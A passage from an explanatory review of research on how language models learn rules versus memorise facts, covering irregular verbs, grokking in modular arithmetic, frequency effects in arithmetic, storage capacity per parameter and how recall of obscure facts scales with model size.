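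Filtering the text by quality reduced the loss of irregular forms. When a larger model scored the passages and the researchers kept the best 70%, irregular forms declined by only 15.3%. Keeping a random 70% made almost no difference. The scores measured coherence and informativeness, not whether verbs were correct, so the improvement may be a side effect of removing the worst text.

### Regularity without frequency

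In all these studies, a word's own frequency and the influence of its neighbours act together. To measure regularity alone, researchers can leave an item out of training and test whether the model still gets it right. In Plaut and colleagues' formula, this sets the item's own frequency to zero, leaving only the effects of its friends and enemies. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this for photographs in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. Their consistency score is the probability that a model classifies an image correctly after training only on other images from the same collection, averaged over training sets of different sizes.

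Computing the score directly for CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, would require training more than two trillion models. Jiang and colleagues instead drew random subsets containing between 10% and 90% of the images, trained 2,000 models at each size, and tested every model on all the images it had not seen. For ImageNet, a much larger collection, they had the resources to use only one subset size, 70%.

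The scores form a continuum from regular images to exceptions. Most ImageNet classes have a large group of typical images, such as close-ups with the object in the centre, and a smaller number of unusual ones. The lowest-scoring images are mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical, such as a forest on fire. Models often misclassified these even after training on 90% of the collection, sometimes more often than random guessing would. Training on more data lowered accuracy on some of them, because the model learned the general pattern better and applied it where it didn't hold. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who start to say "goed" as they hear more English.

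When images were part of the training set, models learned those with high scores first. The score had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with a model's confidence in the correct label over the course of training. The prediction about scale assumes that a model learns common patterns early and isolated items late, and this result supports that assumption. But a low score alone doesn't show whether an item is a true exception or a mistake in the data. In a collection of house-number photographs, removing the lowest-scoring images at first improved accuracy on new images, because many of the removed images had wrong labels. After about 10,000 removals accuracy fell, because by then the researchers were also removing rare but correctly labelled images.

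A small group of items can be hard to learn when many similar items follow a different pattern. In *When Irregularity Helps*, Zhang (2026) trained two small transformers to form the past tense of 3,958 Japanese verbs, each listed once so that no verb could benefit from being common. One large class of 1,298 verbs simply replaces -ru with -ta, so *taberu*, "to eat", becomes *tabeta*. Another 37 verbs look as if they belong to this class but double the consonant, so *akirekaeru*, "to be shocked", becomes *akirekaetta*. These 37 follow a consistent pattern but make up only 0.9% of the data. Zhang reports that they caused 15.8% of one model's errors, over 17 times their share of the data. A similar group of 119 verbs, which has more similar verbs that form the past tense the same way, caused much less trouble.

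This result is based on very few errors. Zhang's breakdown lists only eight for that model, two of them on the 37 verbs, which would be 25%. For the other model, it lists three out of nine. The 37 verbs account for more than their share of errors in both models, but one or two verbs could change the percentages a lot. Zhang also found that removing the 37 verbs from both training and testing raised accuracy from about 98% to almost 100%. Since most of the errors had been on other verbs, this could mean that the 37 verbs were interfering with them, and the models did sometimes double a consonant wrongly, as in *dekitta* for *dekita*. But removing all the irregular verbs, including these 37, helped less. Zhang concludes that some irregularity is useful to a model, though with so few errors, chance could also explain the difference.

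### Rare rules

The Japanese verbs also show that models can get a word wrong even when it follows a pattern, if the pattern is rare. A new word has never appeared in the training text, so accuracy depends on how well the model has learned the rule. That may depend more on how often the training text uses the rule than on how complicated the rule is. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*. They asked six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Grok 3, for the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages, and gave the same task to 40 native speakers of each language. The models did best in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. If complexity were decisive, the order would have been English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek.

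The number of speakers predicted accuracy better than a score for grammatical complexity did (277.9 against 290.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better). Spanish and Catalan have almost the same complexity score, but Spanish has about 488 million speakers and Catalan 8 million, and the models were clearly worse in Catalan. These results are suggestive, but four languages are too few to separate the two explanations firmly. Pantelidou and colleagues also could not observe the amount of training text, so they used the number of speakers as a stand-in, and Catalan has more text online than one would expect from its number of speakers. The models did worse in English than in Spanish, although English has about three times as many speakers. This may be because some of the invented English nouns resembled irregular ones; models and people sometimes gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus".

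Many of the Catalan errors involved spelling. The plural of the invented noun *fronja* should be *fronges*, because Catalan changes j to g before e, but both models and people often wrote *fronjes*. The change is regular, so a learner who knows it can apply it to any new noun. Yet a model that has no difficulty with "went" can still get it wrong. "Went" is an extreme exception, but it appears constantly in English text, while the Catalan rule appears in far less text.

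How regular a pattern is and how often it occurs are therefore separate properties, and a rare regular pattern can be harder to learn than a common exception. As with Huang and colleagues' invented tasks, a model may get a rare rule wrong only because it has seen too few examples.

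## Arithmetic and other rule-governed tasks

A learner can get a fixed set of sums right by storing each answer or by learning how to add. Addition modulo 113 shows how the two methods differ in the storage they need. It works like a clock with 113 hours, where 0 comes after 112, so 100 + 20 makes 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits to record, so a full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits. The procedure is to add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, and its length is the same whether it covers ten sums or all 12,769.

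A network that has learned to form the English past tense with -ed must still memorize exceptions such as "went". Modular arithmetic has no exceptions, so a network that has learned the procedure should get every sum right, including those that researchers kept out of training.

### Grokking

A network can memorise its training examples long before it learns the procedure. Power, Burda and colleagues showed this in *Grokking* (2022) by training transformers of about 400,000 parameters on equations modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In one run, the network trained on half of all possible divisions, where a divided by b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it did little better than chance for about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect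 only near step one million. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking.

The delay was longest when the network had barely enough equations to learn from. For one operation, which combines two reorderings of five objects, the networks needed roughly a quarter of the equations. Near that point, removing another 1% of the equations lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With plenty of equations, accuracy on the training and test sets rose closer together. But networks don't always find a rule, even when its formula is short. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training equations within the 100,000 steps that Power and colleagues allowed, even when trained on 95% of the equations.

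### What memorising costs

It is not obvious why further training should change a network that already gets every training equation right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, point to weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large parameters:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that gives the right answers can still lower its prediction loss by giving those answers higher scores. That usually takes larger parameters, which increase the penalty. Varma and colleagues call a mechanism inside the network a circuit, and a circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small parameters. When two circuits both get the training equations right, training gradually strengthens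 the more efficient one and weakens the other.

A memorising circuit has to change with nearly every equation added to the training set, so it needs larger parameters to stay equally confident. A circuit that carries out the procedure needs no change, because it already handles the new equation. Suppose each memorised answer adds one unit of parameter size and the procedure takes 1,000 units in total. Memorising then takes fewer units until the training set reaches 1,000 equations, after which the procedure does. Varma and colleagues call this crossing point the critical dataset size. The delay in grokking also requires the network to memorise answers faster than it learns the procedure.

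They tested this on addition modulo 113. To measure the parameter norm needed for memorising alone, they trained networks on random answers, which no procedure can produce. To measure the norm needed for the procedure alone, they trained networks on many equations and kept the networks in which over 95% of the output came from a trigonometric method that networks are known to use for this task. As the number of equations grew, the norm needed for a given score rose in the memorising networks and stayed the same in the networks using the procedure, although in the latter it differed considerably from one random starting point to another.

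The account also predicted, before anyone had reported it, that a network that has learned the procedure should lose it if training continues on too few equations, because the table then needs smaller weights than the procedure. Varma and colleagues trained a network on all the sums until it was perfect and then continued with only some of them. When the remaining set was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell to almost zero. The change was abrupt and came at the same set size whatever the strength of the weight decay. They call this ungrokking. It differs from the interference seen with English verbs, where examples of one pattern overwrite another, because every remaining sum was consistent with the procedure.

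Later measurements fit the idea that networks move to a solution with smaller weights. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked the parameter norm, a measure of the weights' overall size, in 20 runs, 14 of which had a clear delay between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the norm was lower when the network generalised than when it had finished memorising. Networks whose norm shrank faster also generalised sooner.

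Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, however, because the million-step run by Power and colleagues didn't use any. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking occurs without it, and suspect that ordinary training has a similar but weaker effect. They also expect changes to be less abrupt in realistic models, which have many circuits of intermediate efficiency. Still, their argument supports the prediction that errors on a rule disappear together, unlike errors on unrelated facts, which take more storage as their number grows. Researchers have also used efficiency to explain why training on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour broadly, which a later section discusses.

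### Larger networks memorise faster

The efficiency argument compares two solutions in the same network and doesn't show how the outcome depends on the network's size. A lack of room for the table, which would lead small networks to learn the procedure instead, is only part of the answer, as Song and Ye (2026) found in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*

Researchers trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo various primes. They first measured the networks' capacity to store random answers, which was about 0.785 bits per parameter. Half of the divisions modulo 113 contain about 43,000 bits of answers, so a network should need about 55,000 parameters to store them all. The smallest networks that solved both the training and the test equations had slightly fewer parameters than that, so they must have found something more compact than a table of answers. Somewhat larger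 networks had room for the table, but they also learned the procedure without memorising first. The delay between memorising the training equations and solving the test equations appeared consistently only in still larger networks.

Song and Ye explain this by speed. When they trained networks on random answers, the number of passes through the data needed to memorise them depended on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the answers would fill:

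passes ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f)

Memorising takes about 3,100 passes when the answers would fill half of the network's capacity, but only about 37 when they would fill a tenth. Larger networks also learn the procedure faster, but the gain is smaller, so beyond a certain size the network memorises before it generalises. The size at which the two times were equal correlated with the size at which grokking began, though there was a consistent gap between them. The fitted curves also implied that for primes above about 168, no network size would produce the delay between memorising and generalising in every run. This prediction held for the primes 197 and 199.

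So a small network can learn a rule, and a larger one may even memorise examples first. But these networks had nothing else to learn, while a language model's training data mixes arithmetic with billions of words about other things.

### Competition between tasks

Huang and colleagues explain why size matters in such a mixture, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has to perform several tasks, each of which makes up a certain share of the training data. Each task depends on a number of features of the input, and each feature has a weight, which is the amount of error on that task that disappears once the network represents the feature. The tasks use different features but share one layer of N units, which has room for N features. To make the average loss as small as possible, the network has to keep the N features with the highest utility:

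utility = the task's share of the data × the feature's weight

Suppose two tasks have shares of 0.95 and 0.05, and the features in each have weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The ranking then begins as follows.

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first feature | 0.95 × 1 = 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second feature | 0.95 × 1/4 = 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third feature | 0.95 × 1/9 = 0.106 |
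| 4 | Common task, fourth feature | 0.95 × 1/16 = 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first feature | 0.05 × 1 = 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth feature | 0.95 × 1/25 = 0.038 |

A network with four units learns none of the rare task, however long it trains. Replacing the common task's fourth feature with the rare task's first would add 0.059 to the average loss and remove only 0.050. With a fifth unit, the network learns the rare task's first feature, which removes about 61% of the error on that task if the series of weights continues indefinitely. The rare task's second feature ranks tenth, so a network needs ten units to learn it.

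A network can also learn the rare task without getting larger if its training data changes. If the rare task's share rises from 5% to 6%, its first feature has a utility of 0.060, just above the 0.059 of the common task's fourth feature, so the four-unit network learns the rare task's feature. The same network could learn several features of the rare task if it trained on that task alone. Huang and colleagues therefore note that post-training can teach small models tasks they failed to learn in pretraining.

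In simulations with 32 tasks, wider networks learned rarer tasks, and the error on each task closely matched the formula. Training for ten times as long did not lower the loss, so the narrower networks' failure to learn the rarer tasks was not just due to too little training.

### Learning and forgetting

The utility rule describes where training ends. To show how a network fails to learn a rare task along the way, Huang and colleagues consider a single unit and two tasks. Each example turns the unit slightly towards the feature that its task needs. Let θ be the angle by which a rare example has turned the unit away from the common task. Each common example then turns it back, and after G of them

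θ_G ≈ θ₀ × e^(−2ηG)

where η is the size of the training step and the angle is small. If η is 0.01 and 100 common examples come between two rare ones, about 14% of the effect is left when the next rare example arrives. The unit learns a little and forgets most of it, over and over. With two units, one can settle on each task.

Extra units also help by weakening the updates that cause the forgetting. As in the 1986 past-tense network, examples that a network already gets right hardly change it. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined update from the common tasks can't exceed a limit proportional to the square root of the remaining error on those tasks. If widening the network cuts that error by a factor of 100, the limit falls by a factor of 10, and the network is more likely to retain what it has learned from a rare example.

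Rare tasks usually have two disadvantages, few examples and long gaps between them. To separate their effects, the researchers withheld one task for as many as 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missing examples in a single batch, keeping the total number the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on. Memorising a few examples for a while can therefore help a network learn a rule. In Song and Ye's experiments, memorisation competed with rule learning, but their networks trained on nothing that would erase what they had learned.

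### Two invented tasks in real language models

Huang and colleagues then tested the account in OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. They trained models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with the two invented tasks from the first section mixed in.

In both tasks, 100 arbitrary words have hidden values from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a third word shows whether the first has a lower value than the second. For example, "address analyze pony" means that "address" has a lower value than "analyze", because "pony" stands for "true". In the addition task, the third word's value is the sum of the first two words' values, modulo 100. The words' ordinary meanings give no clue to their values, so a model has to infer them from the examples. At the lowest rate, one example every ten batches, a model is trained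 on only about 5,000 examples in a full run of 50,000 steps.

As described earlier, the larger models learned much rarer versions of the tasks than the small ones, judging by word pairs kept out of training. Addition was harder, and only the larger models went from memorising to generalising, and only when examples were fairly frequent.

The models' internal activity also suggests that they had learned more than a table of memorized answers. In a model that had learned the comparison task, an early layer represented the words along a single line in their hidden order. When the researchers replaced one word's position on this line with another's, the model's answer changed to match the second word's hidden value in 96% of cases.

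The researchers also found direct evidence of interference. They compared the updates from ordinary text with the direction that would most improve the comparison task, looking only at the units most involved in that task. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average similarity was about 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with large swings from batch to batch. In the 1-billion-parameter model it was practically zero, so ordinary text barely changed what the model had learned about the task.

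Huang and colleagues present this as one explanation among several, since larger models can also represent more and learn more from each example. They did not test larger models, extreme task frequencies, or small models trained on far more text than usual, though many small models are now trained that way. They also varied task complexity only in the simple networks, not in the language models.

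### When accuracy depended on the numbers

Everyday arithmetic has been a less clear case, because language models in the early 2020s handled some numbers better than others. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. They also counted how often each number occurs in GPT-J's public training text.

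With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplication problems right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth in the training data than when it was among the least common tenth. On addition, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the less common numbers occurred millions of times in the training data. GPT-J's multiplication accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, although a model that carried out the procedure correctly should do about equally well with both.

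The gap disappeared on one task, converting decades to years, which only requires putting a zero at the end of the number. With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-J got every case right. On multiplication, two smaller models trained on the same text, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, were right mostly when the numbers were common. Moving up to GPT-J therefore added correct answers roughly in order of how common the numbers were, as predicted for separate facts.

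Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency caused the difference. Numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common and easy to multiply, so some of the difference may come from how hard the problems are. But the result shows that even when a task follows a strict rule, a model's errors on it can look like gaps in memorized facts. The prediction depends on what the model has learned, and the nature of the task is only a rough guide to that.

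### Removing memorised text

Later evidence comes from editing a model's weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 that let it recite passages from its training text. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction. Average curvature is high in directions that many texts rely on. It is low in directions that matter for only one memorised passage, because changing the weights in those directions doesn't affect the loss on other texts.

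The researchers measured this average over about 20 million tokens. They then split weight matrices in three late layers into components and removed those with the lowest curvature. Of the training passages that the original model had recited word for word, the edited model recited only 3.4%. They then retested it on other tasks and expressed its accuracy as a percentage of the original model's:

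| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |

Accuracy barely fell on common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, but it fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. Arithmetic, the most rule-governed task, declined more than factual recall overall. In one word problem, the edited model got only the final addition wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both models wrote out the same steps and found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but the original model gave the total as 260 and the edited model gave 220.

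A model of this size may store many sums as separate items. Merullo and colleagues allow for this, but they also suggest that exact calculation may need specialised parts of the network that other tasks seldom use. Their method can't easily distinguish these explanations because it averages curvature over ordinary text, and a procedure that few texts require would have low curvature, just as a memorised passage does. Damage to arithmetic therefore shows that the model did it with rarely used components, which could hold either a table of sums or a procedure. Testing the edited model on many sums of differing frequency would help, since a model that had lost a table entry by entry should still answer common sums more accurately than rare ones.

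### Mathematics in late 2026

Newer models no longer have GPT-J's trouble with two-digit multiplication. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

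Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checking program, written independently of Lean's own, accepted all nearly 1.5 million declarations behind the theorems. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, obtained matching results at MIT, including acceptance by a third program.

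Few tasks are as strictly rule-governed as a formal proof, in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules and a single invalid step is enough for rejection. Claude's claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which was checked in Lean, rules out the idea that language models can only handle rules in short or familiar problems. Claude may still have made mistakes along the way, since Lean rejects invalid steps and only the accepted ones remain in the finished proof. The work also required more than following rules. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a newsletter that collects reactions to the proof, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A model has to learn those theorems or look them up before it can combine them.

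Human guidance also contributed, as Alpöge worked with Claude for months and repeatedly steered it. But such guidance isn't always necessary. Torres reports *Quanta*'s comparison with 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt.

These models differ from GPT-J in more than size. Developers now also train models on problems with answers that a program can check, such as a number or a Lean proof. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the attempt, and training makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. In Huang and colleagues' terms, this gives mathematics a larger share of the training, which should help a model of any size. A wrong digit in a total can also make the whole attempt count as a failure, whereas in ordinary text prediction it adds to the loss on only one token among many. Some of the arithmetic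 errors that have disappeared since GPT-J might therefore have done so even if models had not grown.

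## Obscure facts: how recall grows with model size

A model has to store facts such as the year a museum opened. This takes up room in its parameters, and researchers can estimate how much.

### What one fact costs

Identifying one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses founding years as an example. General knowledge narrows an institution's founding year to about 500 candidates, so identifying the year takes about 9 more bits. Knowing more about institutions in general reduces that number very little. If a model knows that half of all museums opened in the most recent 100 of those years, the average falls only from 8.97 bits to 8.64.

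Better training can't lower this minimum. A million museums could have 500^1,000,000 different combinations of opening years. Two models with identical parameters give identical answers, so for training to succeed whichever combination is true, the parameters need at least that many possible settings, which takes about 9 million bits. This minimum doesn't apply to the addition table in the previous section, because only one table is correct and a short procedure produces it.

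Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information networks can store by training them on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. A program chose all of these at random except the place of work, which was the city of the employer's headquarters. Storing a person's birth date takes about 16 bits, because there are 67,200 possible values, and the other random details together take about 31 more. The place of work takes almost no extra storage, because a model that has learned where the 263 employers are headquartered can work it out for everyone.

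Networks of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. A network with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the details of roughly four million people. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. Recording 100 coin flips takes 100 bits. If a trained network gives the correct sequence a probability of 1 in 2^10, someone who has the network needs only 10 more bits to reconstruct the sequence, so the network must hold the other 90. Adding up the bits held in this way over the training data gave about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

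Other experiments found lower figures. The last column below shows how many founding years, at 9 bits each, would fit into a billion parameters if they stored nothing else.

| Study | What the networks stored | Bits per parameter | Founding years per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* | Random sequences, some much commoner than others | 0.5–1 | 56–111 million |
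| Song and Ye | Random answers to equations | 0.78 | 87 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 111 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 222 million |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 400 million |

All four studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. They used different data, networks and lengths of training, so none of their figures is a universal constant.

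### Why real models hold less

Even at half a bit per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters would have room for almost two billion founding years. Yet Qwen 3 32B, an open model of that size, gets hundreds of questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* wrong, so a lack of space for founding years can't be the only reason for its errors.

This is partly because a real model also has to store grammar, vocabulary, procedures and many other facts, and partly because obscure facts appear too rarely. Allen-Zhu and Li needed 1,000 appearances of each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, and many obscure facts appear fewer than a hundred times.

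The rest of the training text also interferes with learning facts. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much text that was useless for the test. When each fact appeared 100 times, the networks' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When they put a special marker in front of every useful passage, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia, capacity fell by only a factor of 2. The networks were no larger, so most of the loss had come from how they learned, not from a lack of room.

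Larger models have more space to store facts, and they may also need to see a rare fact fewer times to learn it. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* reports that larger networks need fewer repetitions to memorise a sequence, even a random one.

### Fourteen hundred questions

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) is the most extensive test of how recall depends on model size. Its author, Bojie Li, is chief scientist at Pine AI, which makes an AI assistant. The test has 1,400 questions on facts such as founding years, film directors and river mouths, with 345 of them about computer scientists. For each scientist, the model has to name their field and something specific about their work. The test leaves out questions that a model could answer by applying a rule.

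Bojie Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven tiers of 200, from well known to very obscure. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if a model with 235 billion parameters answered it correctly and one with 32 billion did not. The seventh tier contains the questions none of the six could answer. An automated check later removed 89 questions, mostly because a name in them could refer to more than one person or place.

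Bojie Li then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models, which had between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

Every tenfold increase in model size adds about 16 percentage points to overall accuracy, and this trend accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models. Within a single tier, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, which starts to rise at larger sizes for more obscure tiers. A tenfold increase adds about 7 points in the first tier, where small models already do well, 30 in the fourth and only 2 in the seventh.

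Bojie Li sorted the questions into tiers by which models could answer them, so the order of the tiers is not in itself evidence that frequency matters. Comparing names and dates gives better evidence. For the most prominent places and institutions in the test, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure, the figures were 30% and 26%. Text about a famous bridge often repeats its name but seldom mentions when it opened. The founding years of academic journals were easier than the journals' prominence would suggest, and those of towns were harder. Recall seems to depend on how often the particular fact appears in text.

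Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average across 30 comparisons of the same model with and without it, and the benefit disappeared in the most obscure tier. This is expected if the questions test stored facts, because reasoning can help a model retrieve stored information but can't supply a date it never learned.

The fitted line can also be used to estimate a model's size from its score, but the estimates are very rough. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. A model that declines to answer also gets no credit for facts it may know, so cautious models look smaller than they are.

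### Reasoning improves without size, recall hardly does

Small models have improved very quickly on many other tests. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with what they call capability density:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / actual parameters

A 3-billion-parameter model has a density of 2 if it performs as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model. Xiao and colleagues tested 29 open models on five benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, mathematics and programming, and found that the highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024 matched or beat a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier. In a later version covering 51 models, the doubling time was 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing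 Law"* (2025). The team develops small models, so it has an interest in the result.

If the Densing Law applied to obscure facts, newer models should beat older ones of the same size by a growing margin. Bojie Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. In this group, doubling the size added about 4.5 points, so if density doubled every 3.5 months, scores at a given size should rise by about 1.3 points per month. The observed gain was 0.13 points per month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33).

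The same kind of calculation gives very different results for other benchmarks:

| Test | What it mainly covers | Open models | Gain per month at constant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science problems | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder examination questions | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | Examination questions in 57 subjects | 30 | 0.58 points |
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | Obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 points |
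| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |

At constant size, models gained about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and about one point a year on obscure facts. SimpleQA, the other test of plain recall, shows the same lack of progress, though the data cover only ten models. Some of the gains on the reasoning tests may come from developers training on similar questions, but even those gains wouldn't have required a larger model.

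The confidence interval allows for slow improvement, since at its upper end recall per parameter would double about every 14 months. The Densing Law also describes the best models at each date, while these figures average over all the models tested. That difference doesn't affect the contrast between the benchmarks, because Bojie Li used the same method for all of them.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that about 9% of the questions in the first version of the study were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that its scoring code did not match the paper's description. Correcting both problems reduced the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Bojie Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review. Li later revised the scoring and the questions.

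The flat trend over time held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis controlling for developer and model family, excluding the models that define the tiers, and using different scoring. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points per month of zero. They point out that Xiao and colleagues did not intend the Densing Law to cover factual recall, so the result limits the law's scope without refuting it.

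Recall per parameter could still improve. Storing a fact takes a minimum number of bits, so improvement can't continue forever, but current models seem to be far from that limit, and Allen-Zhu and Li's markers show that changing the training text can make a large difference. The finding reflects how developers trained open models between 2023 and 2026, and they may have put more effort into reasoning than into storing obscure dates.

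### Model size and topic frequency together

Smith and colleagues measured frequency separately from model size. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change (about 1.2 million publications) to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas (32 publications). An automated service checked the details of each reference, and another model rated its relevance. These two checks were combined into a quality score between 0 and 1.

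The main analysis used 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. All were dense, which means that they use all their parameters for every token. The fitted formula is

quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of publications on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic occurs in the training text. The formula gives these scores:

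| Publications on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The formula explains 60% of the variation, with size accounting for 42 percentage points and topic frequency for 18. Training matters too, since models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23.

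According to the formula, a model has to be about twice as large to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many publications. That is much less than the sixfold increase in the first section's illustration, which was about individual items. A topic with ten times as many publications doesn't repeat each fact ten times as often, because most new papers also add new facts. The models also chose which references to give, so they could stick to the best-known ones.

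Within topics, larger models recalled less-cited papers. The median paper had 2,419 citations among the references that Llama 3.1 8B got right, and 806 among those that the 405-billion-parameter version got right. This supports the claim that models add facts in order of frequency as they grow, assuming that other texts mention highly cited papers more often.

The smallest models fell back on common patterns. Eight of the nine political science references from a 1-billion-parameter model were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. An 8-billion-parameter model cited someone called Smith on all 24 topics. These mistakes resemble "goed" because the model fills a gap in its knowledge of one item with something common elsewhere.

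### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain the formula in terms of signal and noise. A network represents each fact as a direction in a space with many dimensions. If it has more facts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition, and retrieving one fact also picks up traces of others. Two random directions in a space with n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is about 1% with 10,000 dimensions and 0.1% with a million. In this account, a model recalls a fact when the signal is stronger than the noise, and the signal is stronger for facts that appear often, while the noise is lower in larger models.

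To get from this picture to the formula, Smith and colleagues have to assume that three quantities follow power laws: the strength of a fact's signal as its frequency grows, the number of usable dimensions as the model grows, and the frequency of a topic's facts as its publications increase. They can't test these assumptions separately with their data. They chose the S-shaped curve because it keeps scores between 0 and 1, rather than deriving it from the theory. The account is consistent with the results, but other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

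The study is also limited to scholarly references in English, and the researchers could not see the training text or vary how often a topic appeared in it. One of them, Matthew Smith, co-founded the service that checked the references, so the other four compared its results with human judgements. The two matched in 94% of cases, and the service never classified an invented reference as real.

The formula also suggests how much larger a model must be to recall obscure facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout, a subject with 32 publications. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic. Their published constants give about 33 trillion, which is still more than 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both figures are far beyond the model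 sizes they tested.

### Does knowledge stop improving with size?

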